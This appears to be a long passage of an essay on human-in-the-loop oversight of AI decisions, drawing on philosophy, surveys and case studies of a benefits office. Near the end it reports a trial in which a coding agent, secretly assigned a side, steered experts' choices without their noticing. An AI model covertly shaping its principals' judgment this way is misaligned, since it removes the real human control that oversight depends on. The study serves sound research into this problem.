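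1. Helping the father is neither better nor worse than helping the trainee.
2. The father's landlord now offers to write off a further £20 if he pays today. This makes helping him slightly better than it was.
3. Helping him is still not better than helping the trainee.
4. If the two options had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better one.
5. So they were not equally good.

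Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are very different in kind but roughly as valuable as each other overall. In her example, a dollop of cream improves a slice of apple pie but need not make it tastier than lemon sorbet. The two desserts can still be compared, since a thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a generous slice of pie.

One objection is that one option really is better and we just cannot tell which. If two suitcases feel about the same weight, adding a postcard to one will not show us which is heavier, though one probably is. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain the dessert case, because nobody is better placed than you to say which tastes better to you now. She then extends the point to larger choices, where it is less secure because, for instance, nobody knows whether the trainee will find work. But even if the office could foresee both applicants'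 lives in detail, it might still not know how to weigh a settled childhood against a career.

### Machines that always find a winner

A machine with several goals usually combines them into one score. Suppose the office rates each grant out of 10 for the hardship it relieves and for the prospects it creates. The father's grant gets 8 and 5, and the trainee's gets 5 and 9. Which grant scores higher overall depends on how much weight hardship has relative to prospects.

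| Weight on hardship | Father | Trainee | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 | Trainee |
| 60% | 6.8 | 6.6 | Father |

If an engineer sets the weight at 50%, the machine will choose the trainee and give no sign that the choice was difficult. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that no machine built this way can identify a hard choice, because a single score always produces either a winner or a tie. Another common method discards only the options that are worse in every respect, but this leaves too many options. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both stay on the list, because each offers something the other does not.

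Wang tentatively proposes giving the machine several reasonable sets of weights. If every set ranks the same option first, the machine acts on it; otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. With weights of 50% and 60%, our machine would treat the hardship grant as a hard choice, even if the father's 8 rose to 8.1, as the small improvement argument requires. But someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the office allowed only those between 50% and 55%, every set would rank the trainee first, and the machine would not treat the choice as hard.

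Language models can already label a choice as hard. Wang doubts that this solves the problem, because such a model predicts text about a decision and has no stake in either option. He also doubts that training data could teach it to distinguish options that are on a par from options whose merits are merely uncertain. That distinction matters less to the office than to a philosopher, because the office has grounds to refer a case to a person if experienced officials would hesitate over it for either reason. The office can also test whether the model flags the same cases as those officials.

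### Commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and pass them to people. She does not want people to approve every decision. She thinks machines will inevitably make many choices for us, and she rejects limiting them to giving advice. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project in which she is trying to build her proposal into the design of AI systems.

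On Chang's account, a person who receives a hard choice can commit to one option instead of looking harder for the answer. Committing means putting themselves behind that option and so giving themselves a new reason for it. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of a woman who commits to Harry and thereby makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, though he had been only on a par with Tom and Dick. People can also drift into an option without committing to it. Chang thinks a machine could predict what we would commit to, but could not commit for us.

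A reviewer who approves whichever applicant the machine puts first has presumably drifted. This may do little harm once. But if the machine's weights slightly favour trainees, the fund will favour them in every close case, which is a policy that nobody chose. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang similarly says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts our values, and that acting on the distortion at scale produces misalignment.

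Chang's account fits private life better than public office. Someone who chooses between philosophy and law is deciding what sort of person to be, but an official who awards a grant is spending other people's money on one stranger rather than another. If he commits to keeping families in their homes, the trainee loses because that official was on duty. Chang also holds that people may undo a commitment the next moment, as when someone gets cold feet before a wedding. An official who did this would treat Monday's applicants differently from Tuesday's for no reason they could have foreseen.

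A lottery might be fairer. Chang says how two options compare never permits a coin toss in a hard choice, but this seems to leave room for outside reasons for using one, such as impartiality between applicants. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for small choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but often inappropriate for grave ones. He also notes that passing hard choices to people can defeat the purpose of having a machine. A car that handed its driver every difficult trade-off between safety and progress would be dangerous.

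### Doubt about what is right

The problem Cox calls normative uncertainty arises even if every choice has a best answer. It is doubt about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the facts. Suppose a man has missed three appointments without a good reason, and the office must either stop his payments for a month (option X) or send him a warning (option Y). On view A, fairness to claimants who keep the rules matters most. On view B, the state must never leave anyone without food. The manager thinks view A is 60% likely to be right.

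| | View A (60%) | View B (40%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: stop the money | 10 | −50 | −14 |
| Y: send a warning | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |

If the manager follows the likelier view, she will stop the money. If she also considers the stakes, she will multiply each score by the probability of its view and add the results for each option. That gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14 for stopping the money and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4 for the warning. Stopping the money scores one point more than the warning if view A is right and 60 points less if view B is right, so view A would have to be more than 98% likely for stopping the money to score higher overall.

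The calculation assumes that a point means the same on both views. Suppose we divide view B's scores by 100, to −0.5 and 0.1. View B still ranks the options the same way and in the same proportions, but stopping the money now scores higher overall, at 5.8 to 5.44. Neither view determines which scale is correct, and some moral views may not be numerical at all. Cox acknowledges this difficulty and says nobody has solved it.

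One of her examples avoids the problem. A judge thinks it slightly more likely than not that the correct legal theory allows a ruling for either side, but sees a serious chance that the correct theory is a rival one that requires a ruling for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories, so the judge can see that it is the safer choice without a common scale. A machine that follows only the likelier theory might still rule for the defendant.

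Many automated systems work like that machine. If engineers give the benefits machine view A as its objective, the −50 appears nowhere in its program. The machine will treat a man with savings and a man with a hungry baby alike, because the difference between them matters only on view B. Cox thinks people sense this when they complain that machines do not judge them as individuals. But an official who mostly accepts view A can learn about the baby and decide that, in this case, the risk of being wrong is too great.

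The same criticism applies to an official who follows a rigid rule, so it is more an objection to settling moral questions too early than to using machines. Engineers could also program the weighted calculation. They would have to fix the 60%, the 40% and the exchange rate between the two views in advance, and all of these are open to doubt, but the calculation would at least include the hungry baby.

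Cox accepts that some newer systems avoid the simplest form of her objection. In an "assistance game", a machine starts out uncertain about what its user wants, acts cautiously and asks questions. This helps if the manager knows what she wants but has failed to specify it, and helps less if she is unsure what she ought to want, because she can't answer the questions. A language model can go further by setting out both views, pointing out that the baby matters on one of them, and showing the manager where her principles conflict. Cox thinks this may be one of the best uses of machines in judging, though she worries that a model's flattery may make its user overconfident.

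A model that can do all this is not tied to a single crude objective. But its training still shaped how much weight it tends to give each view, as Wang notes of models trained on a written set of principles. The office may not know what those weights are. Human officials also have leanings they did not choose, but their disagreements can show that a question is open to doubt, just as they could expose the student loan error.

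### Who may settle it

When no answer is best, or nobody knows which answer is best, whoever decides is also choosing which values come first. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) says that in such cases we are "not detectives but authors". He extends Chang's idea of commitment from individuals to companies and societies, which must decide, for example, whether to favour the worst off or those who would benefit most.

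This suggests an argument from self-government. A community is entitled to choose its own priorities where reason does not determine them. If a machine chooses instead, the community loses something even if the choice is good. The argument passes the equal-performance test because it doesn't depend on the machine making a mistake.

AI companies argued publicly over a version of this question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour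 of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide worse. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke out against a handover.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), describes how he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a particular task. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) lists driving a car and designing a cancer drug among his examples of such tasks. He thinks automating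 them is often desirable, though companies may sometimes need to slow down or stop. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

The case for handing decisions over is strongest where people largely agree on what counts as success, such as fewer crashes or fewer deaths from cancer. It gives no guidance on the hardship fund, where people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whom to help. Amodei's distinction follows roughly this line, but many jobs fall on both sides of it. Checking whether an income is over the limit is simply a task, but deciding thousands of times what counts as a "good reason" to miss an appointment also sets a policy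 on how strict the state should be. Even in driving, Wang describes how engineers weight safety against progress and comfort, and so help to determine how much risk each road user bears, although no one claims that the weights express a considered ethical judgement.

Communities already let unelected judges and central bankers make choices of this kind, so self-government cannot require voters to make them all. It does seem to require that voters know they have delegated a choice, can roughly follow how it is being made, and can take it back. A machine could in principle make such choices under those conditions. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics. If Harari is right, people could keep the formal power to take decisions back but not know when to use it.

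### Committing in advance

People can also commit to a priority before any case arises. Parliament could require hardship funds to put families with children first, and a machine that then chose the father would be carrying out a human commitment.

Wang describes a real attempt to prepare such a choice. When a donor's liver becomes available, it can go to a sicker patient if it is sent further, but the journey takes time and may damage the organ. Researchers used American records to simulate hundreds of possible rules. One of them ranked every patient in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor. For each rule, they calculated the number of deaths, how much access varied between regions, and how far the livers travelled. They discarded the rules that did worse than another on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers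 adopt a rule, a computer can rank the patients for each liver, and surgeons have no hard choice left to make.

Setting a rule in advance seems a better way for a community to govern itself than leaving each liver to whoever is on duty. The public can debate the rule beforehand, it applies to everyone alike, and a later government can change it. By the other-place test, then, most hard choices that recur often are better made by the people who write the rules than by a reviewer in the loop. This assumes that the rule-makers actually made the choice. If a contractor set the distance penalty while configuring the software, adding a surgeon's signature to each ranking would not make the penalty a public decision.

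Making rules in advance has a drawback, which Cox discusses in terms of the "scope of choice", or how much to decide at once. She compares broad and narrow scope to ordering from a set menu and ordering à la carte. She thinks cars need a broad scope, because there is no time to deliberate in an emergency and human drivers rely on rules of thumb too. Courts have more reason to decide narrowly, because part of their job is to confront hard cases, and a new case can raise doubts about a rule that had seemed obvious. For example, the liver rule might look fair until it is applied to a patient who lives far from every donor hospital because the government moved her there.

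### What remains for the person handling the case

Even with rules, some cases will depend on a judgement that the rule-makers left open or never foresaw. Suppose 300 of the office's claims depend on whether someone had a "good reason", and experienced officials disagree about 60 of them. At half an hour each, reviewing those 60 would take 30 hours, far less than reviewing every claim.

In these cases, the official has to notice what makes the decision difficult, choose, and record a reason that his colleagues can follow or dispute. This is different from checking the machine's work, since there may be no error to find. If the office publishes his reasons, similar claimants can expect similar treatment, and parliament can step in if it dislikes the pattern. His choices then help develop the public rule, which answers much of the worry about private commitments. He should also be free to refer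 choices he considers too important for him to someone with more authority.

Sometimes the official is the wrong person to make the decision. Chang imagines a patient whose only treatment options would cause either severe pain for a week or a moderate headache for a year. A machine might recommend one and a doctor approve it, which would satisfy any law that required a human in the loop. But if the two options are on a par, medical expertise cannot settle which to choose, and the patient should decide.

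## Whether reassurance is a good enough reason

A doctor who approves a machine's recommendation unchanged may reassure the patient without improving the treatment. Many people clearly want a human to take part in decisions about them. It is less clear whether this wish is evidence that human involvement matters morally, or whether it is acceptable for an office to satisfy it with a human who has no effect on the decision.

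### What people want

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, surveyed people in the United States and Canada. In one study, about 240 people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions on the road, and rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale. The driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The gap for parole decisions was almost the same. Participants knew nothing about how well the machine would decide, so they may have expected it to do badly. In another study, participants learned that a risky operation on an injured child had succeeded. They still found the choice to operate more acceptable when a doctor made it than when a computer did, though the gap was only 0.62 standard deviations.

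Bigman and Gray also asked people to choose between the doctor and the computer. When each had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. Most people were willing to give up the human for a large gain in accuracy, but 28% stayed with a doctor whose decisions failed five times as often. Accuracy seemed to matter only when people could compare the two directly. Other participants rated either the doctor or the computer alone, and they found a computer with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with 75%.

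Very little human involvement may be enough to satisfy people. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people about the operation, 64 wanted a doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 4 wanted the computer alone. In an online experiment published in 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found that people had more trust in AI-assisted care plans after learning that humans were still in the decision loop.

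In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments on how fair people think human and AI judges are. People rated the human judges as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some circumstances, they thought an AI judge was no less fair than a human one.

Two later experiments in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested the human in the loop directly. The 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. The third arrangement closed the fairness gap even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among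 some others. Participants were rating procedures they had only read about, though, and a defendant waiting for a real sentence might be harder to satisfy.

People who use an algorithm themselves also seem content with token control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people to predict how students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could use their own guesses or a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In a study of 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points.

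A later study of 816 people varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could not adjust them, 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 points, and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2. A 2-point change makes little difference to a prediction that is typically off by 17.5 points. But people who could make even this small change predicted better than people who could make none, because more of them used the model. The participants were more like the benefits office's reviewers than its claimants, since they were deciding whether to use a tool and it was not being used to judge them.

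The preference for humans has exceptions. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, presented 2,100 people in Hungary with hypothetical decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and investment. People trusted decisions with human involvement more in every area except investment. This preference was weaker among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities. In an online experiment on redistributing money, *Ruled by robots* (2024) found that over 60% of participants wanted an algorithm to decide instead of a person, although they then rated human decisions more favourably.

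Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds no general aversion to algorithms. In one field experiment, recruiters told applicants for technology jobs that an AI would evaluate them. This raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The prospect of avoiding a human evaluator presumably reassured these women, so an office that adds a human to reassure people may worry some of them instead.

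### An argument for ignoring the preference

Suppose a man believes that driving on the left is the naturally correct way to drive, and we learn that he believes it only because he grew up in Britain. This does not prove him wrong, but his belief no longer gives us any reason to agree with him. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. One can make a similar argument about the preference for humans:

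1. People prefer to have a human involved even when the human adds nothing.
2. So their preference does not respond to anything valuable about human involvement.
3. The best explanation is that people are used to human judges, doctors and officials.
4. They would therefore have this preference whether or not human involvement mattered morally.
5. So the preference is no evidence that it does matter.

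The argument is a problem for anyone who cites polls as proof that people are owed a human decision, or who relies on a widespread feeling that a machine's decision is insulting. It does not affect Susienka's case for bearing moral weight, because she does not base it on surveys.

Even if the human adds nothing to the outcome, as in the experiments, the preference for a human may still respond to something valuable. According to Irlenbusch, listeners in one study valued music made by AI as much as music made by people until they learned where it came from, and then they appreciated it less and would pay less for it. The debunker will call this prejudice, since the sound had not changed. But we value a letter from a friend partly because the friend wrote it, and nobody thinks we are confused if we mind discovering that a program did. The debunker's argument was supposed to settle whether an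 official's decision is more like the letter or the music, and it has not done so.

The experiments also give only limited support to the claim that people want a human who adds nothing. When the doctor and the computer succeeded equally often, choosing the doctor didn't reduce the chance of success, so the 93% of people who did so may have had only a slight preference. Some may not have believed the success rates. Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that people thought human judges fairer mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether an AI judge would let the parties speak or understand their perspective mattered less. People who reason like this think that the human does add something, so their preference is poor evidence for a non-instrumental reason. It ought to disappear once they accept that a machine is as accurate and thorough as a judge.

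Familiarity is only one possible explanation. Hungarians who understood AI well minded it less, perhaps because they were familiar with it, but a simpler explanation is that they knew more about what it can do. Familiarity could also explain their greater acceptance of AI in investment, if they are used to computers in finance, but they may just have thought that investment requires calculation more than compassion.

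Bigman and Gray suggest a different explanation. Their participants rated each decision-maker's capacity to think and to feel. For feeling, which included compassion and guilt, they gave a parole committee 3.70 out of 5 and a computer 1.20. Together, these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability. Susienka objects to machines for a similar reason, that they cannot appreciate what a sentence will mean to the person who serves it. People may therefore be sensing a real lack of respect, much as they can recognise rudeness without a theory of manners. They may also be sensing a lack of accountability, since they cannot ask a computer to justify its decision as they could an official.

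The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes some further evidence for this reply, from four studies by Myers and Everett with 2,604 participants in total. People were warier of moral advice from AI than from humans, but they were also warier of any adviser, human or AI, who reasoned in a utilitarian way, by looking for whatever does the most good overall. They were responding partly to how an adviser reasons, and unfamiliarity with machines cannot explain their wariness of utilitarian human advisers.

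Other results count against it. When Bigman and Gray gave a computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, people thought it somewhat more capable of feeling but not significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker, though they may have found an emotional computer unnerving. The 2026 experiments are stronger evidence against it. If people were sensing whether someone had really considered the defendant, they should have objected to a human who barely scrutinised the algorithm's recommendation, but having such a human involved was enough to close the fairness gap. Perhaps they valued the human's power to say no, which is all Shany and Shereshevsky require. They do not seem to have been looking for the careful attention Susienka requires.

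The debunker is right that people's preference for a human is weak evidence that they are owed one, but familiarity may not be the reason. People's sense of fairness seems to depend on how accurate they expect the decision to be, whether the decision-maker appears to have feelings, and whether a person is involved at all. It may not distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. An office that wants to know whether it owes claimants a human will have to assess the arguments from respect, responsibility and authority directly, because counting how many people agree with them will not help much.

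### Comfort as a benefit

Distress matters even if it isn't evidence that anything is wrong. A parent who leaves a light on for a child who is afraid of the dark does the child some good, even if the fear is groundless. If claimants lie awake because a machine is deciding their claims, the office has a reason to help them, however good the machine's decisions are.

The strength of this reason depends on how much distress people feel, which ratings of fairness and acceptability do not measure. Someone who gives a parole computer 1 out of 5 may disapprove of it without feeling distressed. The harm a reviewer does is easier to estimate. In the earlier calculation, the benefits office's reviewer added 88 errors overall. It would be strange to accept more errors about people's rent money to keep claimants calmer while they wait.

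A reviewer who never changes a decision adds no errors but still spends 500 hours reviewing. Staff could instead use those hours to make 1,000 half-hour telephone calls to worried claimants. The results on robot courts suggest that a hearing and a clearer explanation would also help, and neither requires a human in the loop. A claimant who fears that nobody will listen to her may find an appeals officer's direct number more reassuring than a reviewer she will never meet.

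If the distress does come from unfamiliarity, it will probably fade as people get used to the machine. The office should check from time to time whether claimants still mind, and stop paying for reassurance they no longer need. It should also find out what they mind. Irlenbusch describes experiments in which people were reluctant to hand decisions to a better-performing agent, whether human or AI. People like these want to keep control themselves, which replacing the machine with an official would not let them do.

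### Trust and trustworthiness

A more ambitious defence of reassurance is that institutions need people's trust to function. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites earlier research which found that how fair people think a procedure is affects whether they see government as legitimate and comply with the law. A hospital cannot help patients who refuse an accurate scan because they distrust the machine that reads it. The forecasting experiments show that even a nearly useless power can have good effects, since being able to adjust a model persuaded people to use it, and it was better than their own guesses. A further study by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more forgiving of its errors.

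This is a good argument when the system deserves the trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates four things: whether a system is trustworthy, whether people perceive it to be, whether they trust it, and how they behave, such as whether they follow its advice. These do not always match. In a cross-cultural study the paper cites, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. In the benefits office, testing the machine on student loans makes it more trustworthy, while adding an official's signature to the letter may only make it seem more trustworthy.

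Irlenbusch argues that the aim should be warranted trust, which matches a system's abilities and the safeguards around it, and that more trust is harmful if it leads people to rely on a system too much. One study in his review shows how easily design can affect trust without affecting quality. A truck-sharing platform used a voice chatbot to contact drivers, and their response rates fell by 11% when the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Adding human-sounding vocal fillers, such as "um", reduced this negative effect, although the fillers had no bearing on whether the job on offer was a good one.

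Unearned trust can also do direct harm. In the earlier example of appeals, 90 of the 300 people whom the machine had wrongly refused appealed and got their money. Suppose half of those 90 would not have appealed if they had read in the letter that a staff member had already reviewed their claim. Another 45 people would then have gone without money they were due. The office would also have received fewer appeals, which might have looked like proof that its decisions had improved.

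### Appearing to be in the loop

In *Strange Loops* (2019), Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask whether it matters that humans *appear* to be in the loop, apart from whether they are. A decision may or may not involve human judgement, and may or may not seem to. The benefits office could make decisions of all four kinds.

| | Human judgement is really involved | Human judgement is not really involved |
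|---|---|---|
| **It seems to be involved** | A clerk reads the file, decides, and signs the letter | The machine decides, and the letter carries the name of a caseworker who never saw the file |
| **It does not seem to be involved** | A website promises an automatic decision, but contractors read the files behind the scenes | A website announces an automatic decision, and a machine makes it |

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement makes it harder for people to make decisions about automated systems. For example, a claimant who wrongly believes that a caseworker read her covering letter may not explain her student loan again. Another claimant, who wrongly believes that only a program will see her answers, may describe an illness that she would never have mentioned to a stranger.

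They also argue that such mismatches make it harder for a society to govern automation. If members of parliament believe that officials decide benefit claims, they have no reason to debate whether machines should. They may also respond to a software fault by blaming officials and hiring more of them. If contractors secretly do the work of a supposedly automatic system, parliament may overestimate what machines can do and give them harder tasks. A false impression can therefore do harm even if it comforts every claimant and no individual decision is wrong.

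Wilson and colleagues point out in their criticism of humanwashing that the law can reward a false impression of this kind. Because some of the GDPR's protections cover only fully automated decisions, an organisation may benefit from saying that a human is involved. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to say that their systems had a human in the loop without saying more. This vague description could both reassure claimants and deprive them of legal protection, although the EU court's ruling on credit scores has made this harder under the GDPR.

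Wilson and colleagues suggest that a human who has no evident effect on decisions is probably a case of humanwashing. This is a useful warning sign, but it would be too broad as a definition. A reviewer who reads every refusal with serious consequences and is prepared to defend it may never change an outcome, and an office that describes this accurately misleads nobody. The definition would also leave out an office that boasts of "rigorous human oversight" but whose reviewer corrects three errors a year. It seems better to apply the word wherever an organisation encourages people to overestimate what the human does.

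### A publicity condition

If that is what is wrong with humanwashing, it suggests that using a human to reassure people is acceptable only if they would still be reassured after learning what the human really does. Kant proposed a related test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if one could not openly declare the principle behind it.

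The benefits office could apply the condition by rewriting its letters. Instead of "a member of staff has reviewed your claim", a letter might state that a member of staff spent three minutes on the claim and saw only the machine's recommendation, and that reviewers changed none of the last 10,000 recommendations. If claimants would find this version just as comforting, the office isn't relying on concealment, but if the comfort would vanish, the original sentence reassured them only because they misunderstood it.

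The condition is less strict than it may seem, because it allows some useful reassurance that depends on concealment. A flight attendant who is frightened by severe turbulence does well to look calm, since passengers who knew how she felt might panic. Her concealment would fail if they knew about it, but they could learn that airlines train their crews to look calm in turbulence and still be glad of the general practice. They also have no use for the truth at that moment, whereas a claimant who knows that nobody checked her refusal can appeal against it. An outright lie may be justified in some emergencies, but an office that sends out 10,000 letters a year is doing routine work.

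True statements can also mislead. If a machine is right 99% of the time, careful reviewers should rarely change its recommendations. But claimants who are told only that reviewers change 1% of them may conclude that the reviewers are not paying attention. The office would have to publish the machine's error rate as well, and explain how the two figures are related, before it could tell whether people keep their trust once they know the facts.

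A more serious objection is that the condition may be too easy to satisfy. The 2026 experiments suggest that some people would be content even if they knew the human did very little. They might be less content if they also knew that this scrutiny achieved nothing, so the office should disclose the reviewers' results as well as their duties. Some would probably remain content even then. Others might accept whatever the office told them because they have nowhere else to claim.

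The publicity condition is therefore necessary in ordinary circumstances, but not sufficient. A reviewer may satisfy it and still take up 500 hours that the office could have put to better use testing the machine. Openness also doesn't release the office from its other duties. If the office owes it to someone who may lose her rent money to have a person consider her case, it still has that duty after announcing that nobody will.

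### Three humans who change nothing

Suppose the benefits office employs a reviewer who has never overridden the machine. The machine made 400 errors in 10,000 claims, so he missed all of them, however carefully he read. A claimant who relied on him to catch mistakes would no longer be reassured if she knew his record. She might still be glad that someone had thought about what losing the money would do to her, but only if he did think about it. The office could honestly say that a careful reviewer considers each refusal, as long as it did not present him as a safeguard against error. If he simply clicks "approve", the office could tell her nothing true that ought to reassure her.

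The backup driver in Davidovic's example helps pedestrians trust a self-driving car without making it safer. While a company is gathering evidence, it can honestly tell the public that the driver is there because nobody yet knows whether the car needs one. Once the evidence shows that the driver doesn't make the car safer, pedestrians' trust probably depends on a false belief that he would brake for them. That belief may be dangerous, because a pedestrian who sees the driver behind the wheel might step into the road expecting him to stop.

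Passengers might still take some comfort in his presence if they knew the truth about his role, because they may like having someone on board to help with a wheelchair or deal with a breakdown. In that case the company should call him an attendant, give him those jobs, and move him out of the driver's seat. This would also make it harder to blame him for a crash he could not have prevented.

An official who only delivers the news satisfies the condition most easily. When a police officer tells a family that a relative has died in an accident, nobody thinks the officer caused the death, yet most families would rather hear the news from a person than read it in a text message. Similarly, an official could phone a claimant to tell her that a machine has refused her claim, explain which payments it counted as income, and help her appeal. None of this requires her to think that he made the decision.

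Irlenbusch cites a study in which a human decision-maker overrode an algorithm's score and the person affected saw this as a genuine act of kindness. An official who cannot override the algorithm can be kind to the applicant only in how he treats her during the call. By Susienka's standard, he is merely reporting the machine's answer, so for a grave refusal the call would not replace having someone consider her case. But if she asks, he can truthfully tell her that the decision was not his, and she will still know what the machine took into account and how to challenge the decision.

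## Checking that the reviewer has real influence

An office that says a reviewer took part in a decision should be able to show that the reviewer could have changed the outcome. This doesn't apply to an official who phones a claimant with the machine's decision, since he can admit that he had no part in it. Every reason for having a reviewer, apart from reassurance, requires that the reviewer can affect the outcome. Reviewers who can't affect it correct no errors and have too little control to be responsible. A careful reviewer who never disagrees with the machine shows claimants respect only if the reviewer would have objected to a decision that seemed wrong.

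### What a reviewer needs

In the benefits office, a reviewer would need at least five things:

- **Independent information.** The reviewer needs the claimant's own documents, because a summary that lists a student loan as "income" hides the mistake.
- **Time** to read those documents.
- **Competence** to settle the claim without the machine, and some knowledge of what the machine tends to get wrong.
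- **Authority** to change the outcome.
- **No penalty** for using that authority. A reviewer who must write a page to justify each rejection, but nothing for an approval, pays a price for disagreeing.

Two well-known reports on American health insurers describe reviewers with little real influence. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the requests beforehand. The doctors were qualified and formally able to overrule it, but had no time to find a reason to. Cigna disputed the report. In the same year, STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who didn't risked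 discipline. The company said the algorithm was only a guide.

Ben Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), calls this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation", in which a human merely rubber-stamps an otherwise fully automated decision. His examples include police who search airline passengers flagged by an algorithm. Wagner's criteria for real involvement include time, qualifications, access to relevant information and authority to change the decision. As his title suggests, people who lack these may still take the blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

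### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A reviewer can apparently have nearly everything on the list and still have little influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026 as *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

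Researchers recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative had been subsidising an advice service for its members. The analysts had the data and were responsible for recommending whether to extend the service to every farm or end it.

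On the way, they faced four choices on which competent analysts could differ. As Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, one was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The others were which statistical method to use, which farms to cover, and whether large farms should count for more. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side and to switch sides if the data clearly pointed the other way.

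Across the four choices, the analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. Assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72 of every 100 choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

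On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched. Neither experience, education nor distrust of AI reliably protected them, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may not have been deceiving themselves, since they remembered most of their decisions accurately and someone who accepts a good argument can reasonably call the conclusion her own. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.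 Either way, the opposite coin flip would usually have led them to the opposite choice, so their sense of ownership was no evidence that they had affected the outcome.

This is awkward for anyone who wants people to make the choices that have no single right answer, because all four choices were of that kind. If the benefits office sends its 60 disputed "good reason" claims to an official along with the machine's recommendations, those recommendations may still determine most of the outcomes.

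The trial has several limits. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a final recommendation when the agent preferred it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, but this analysis was exploratory and so is weaker evidence. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

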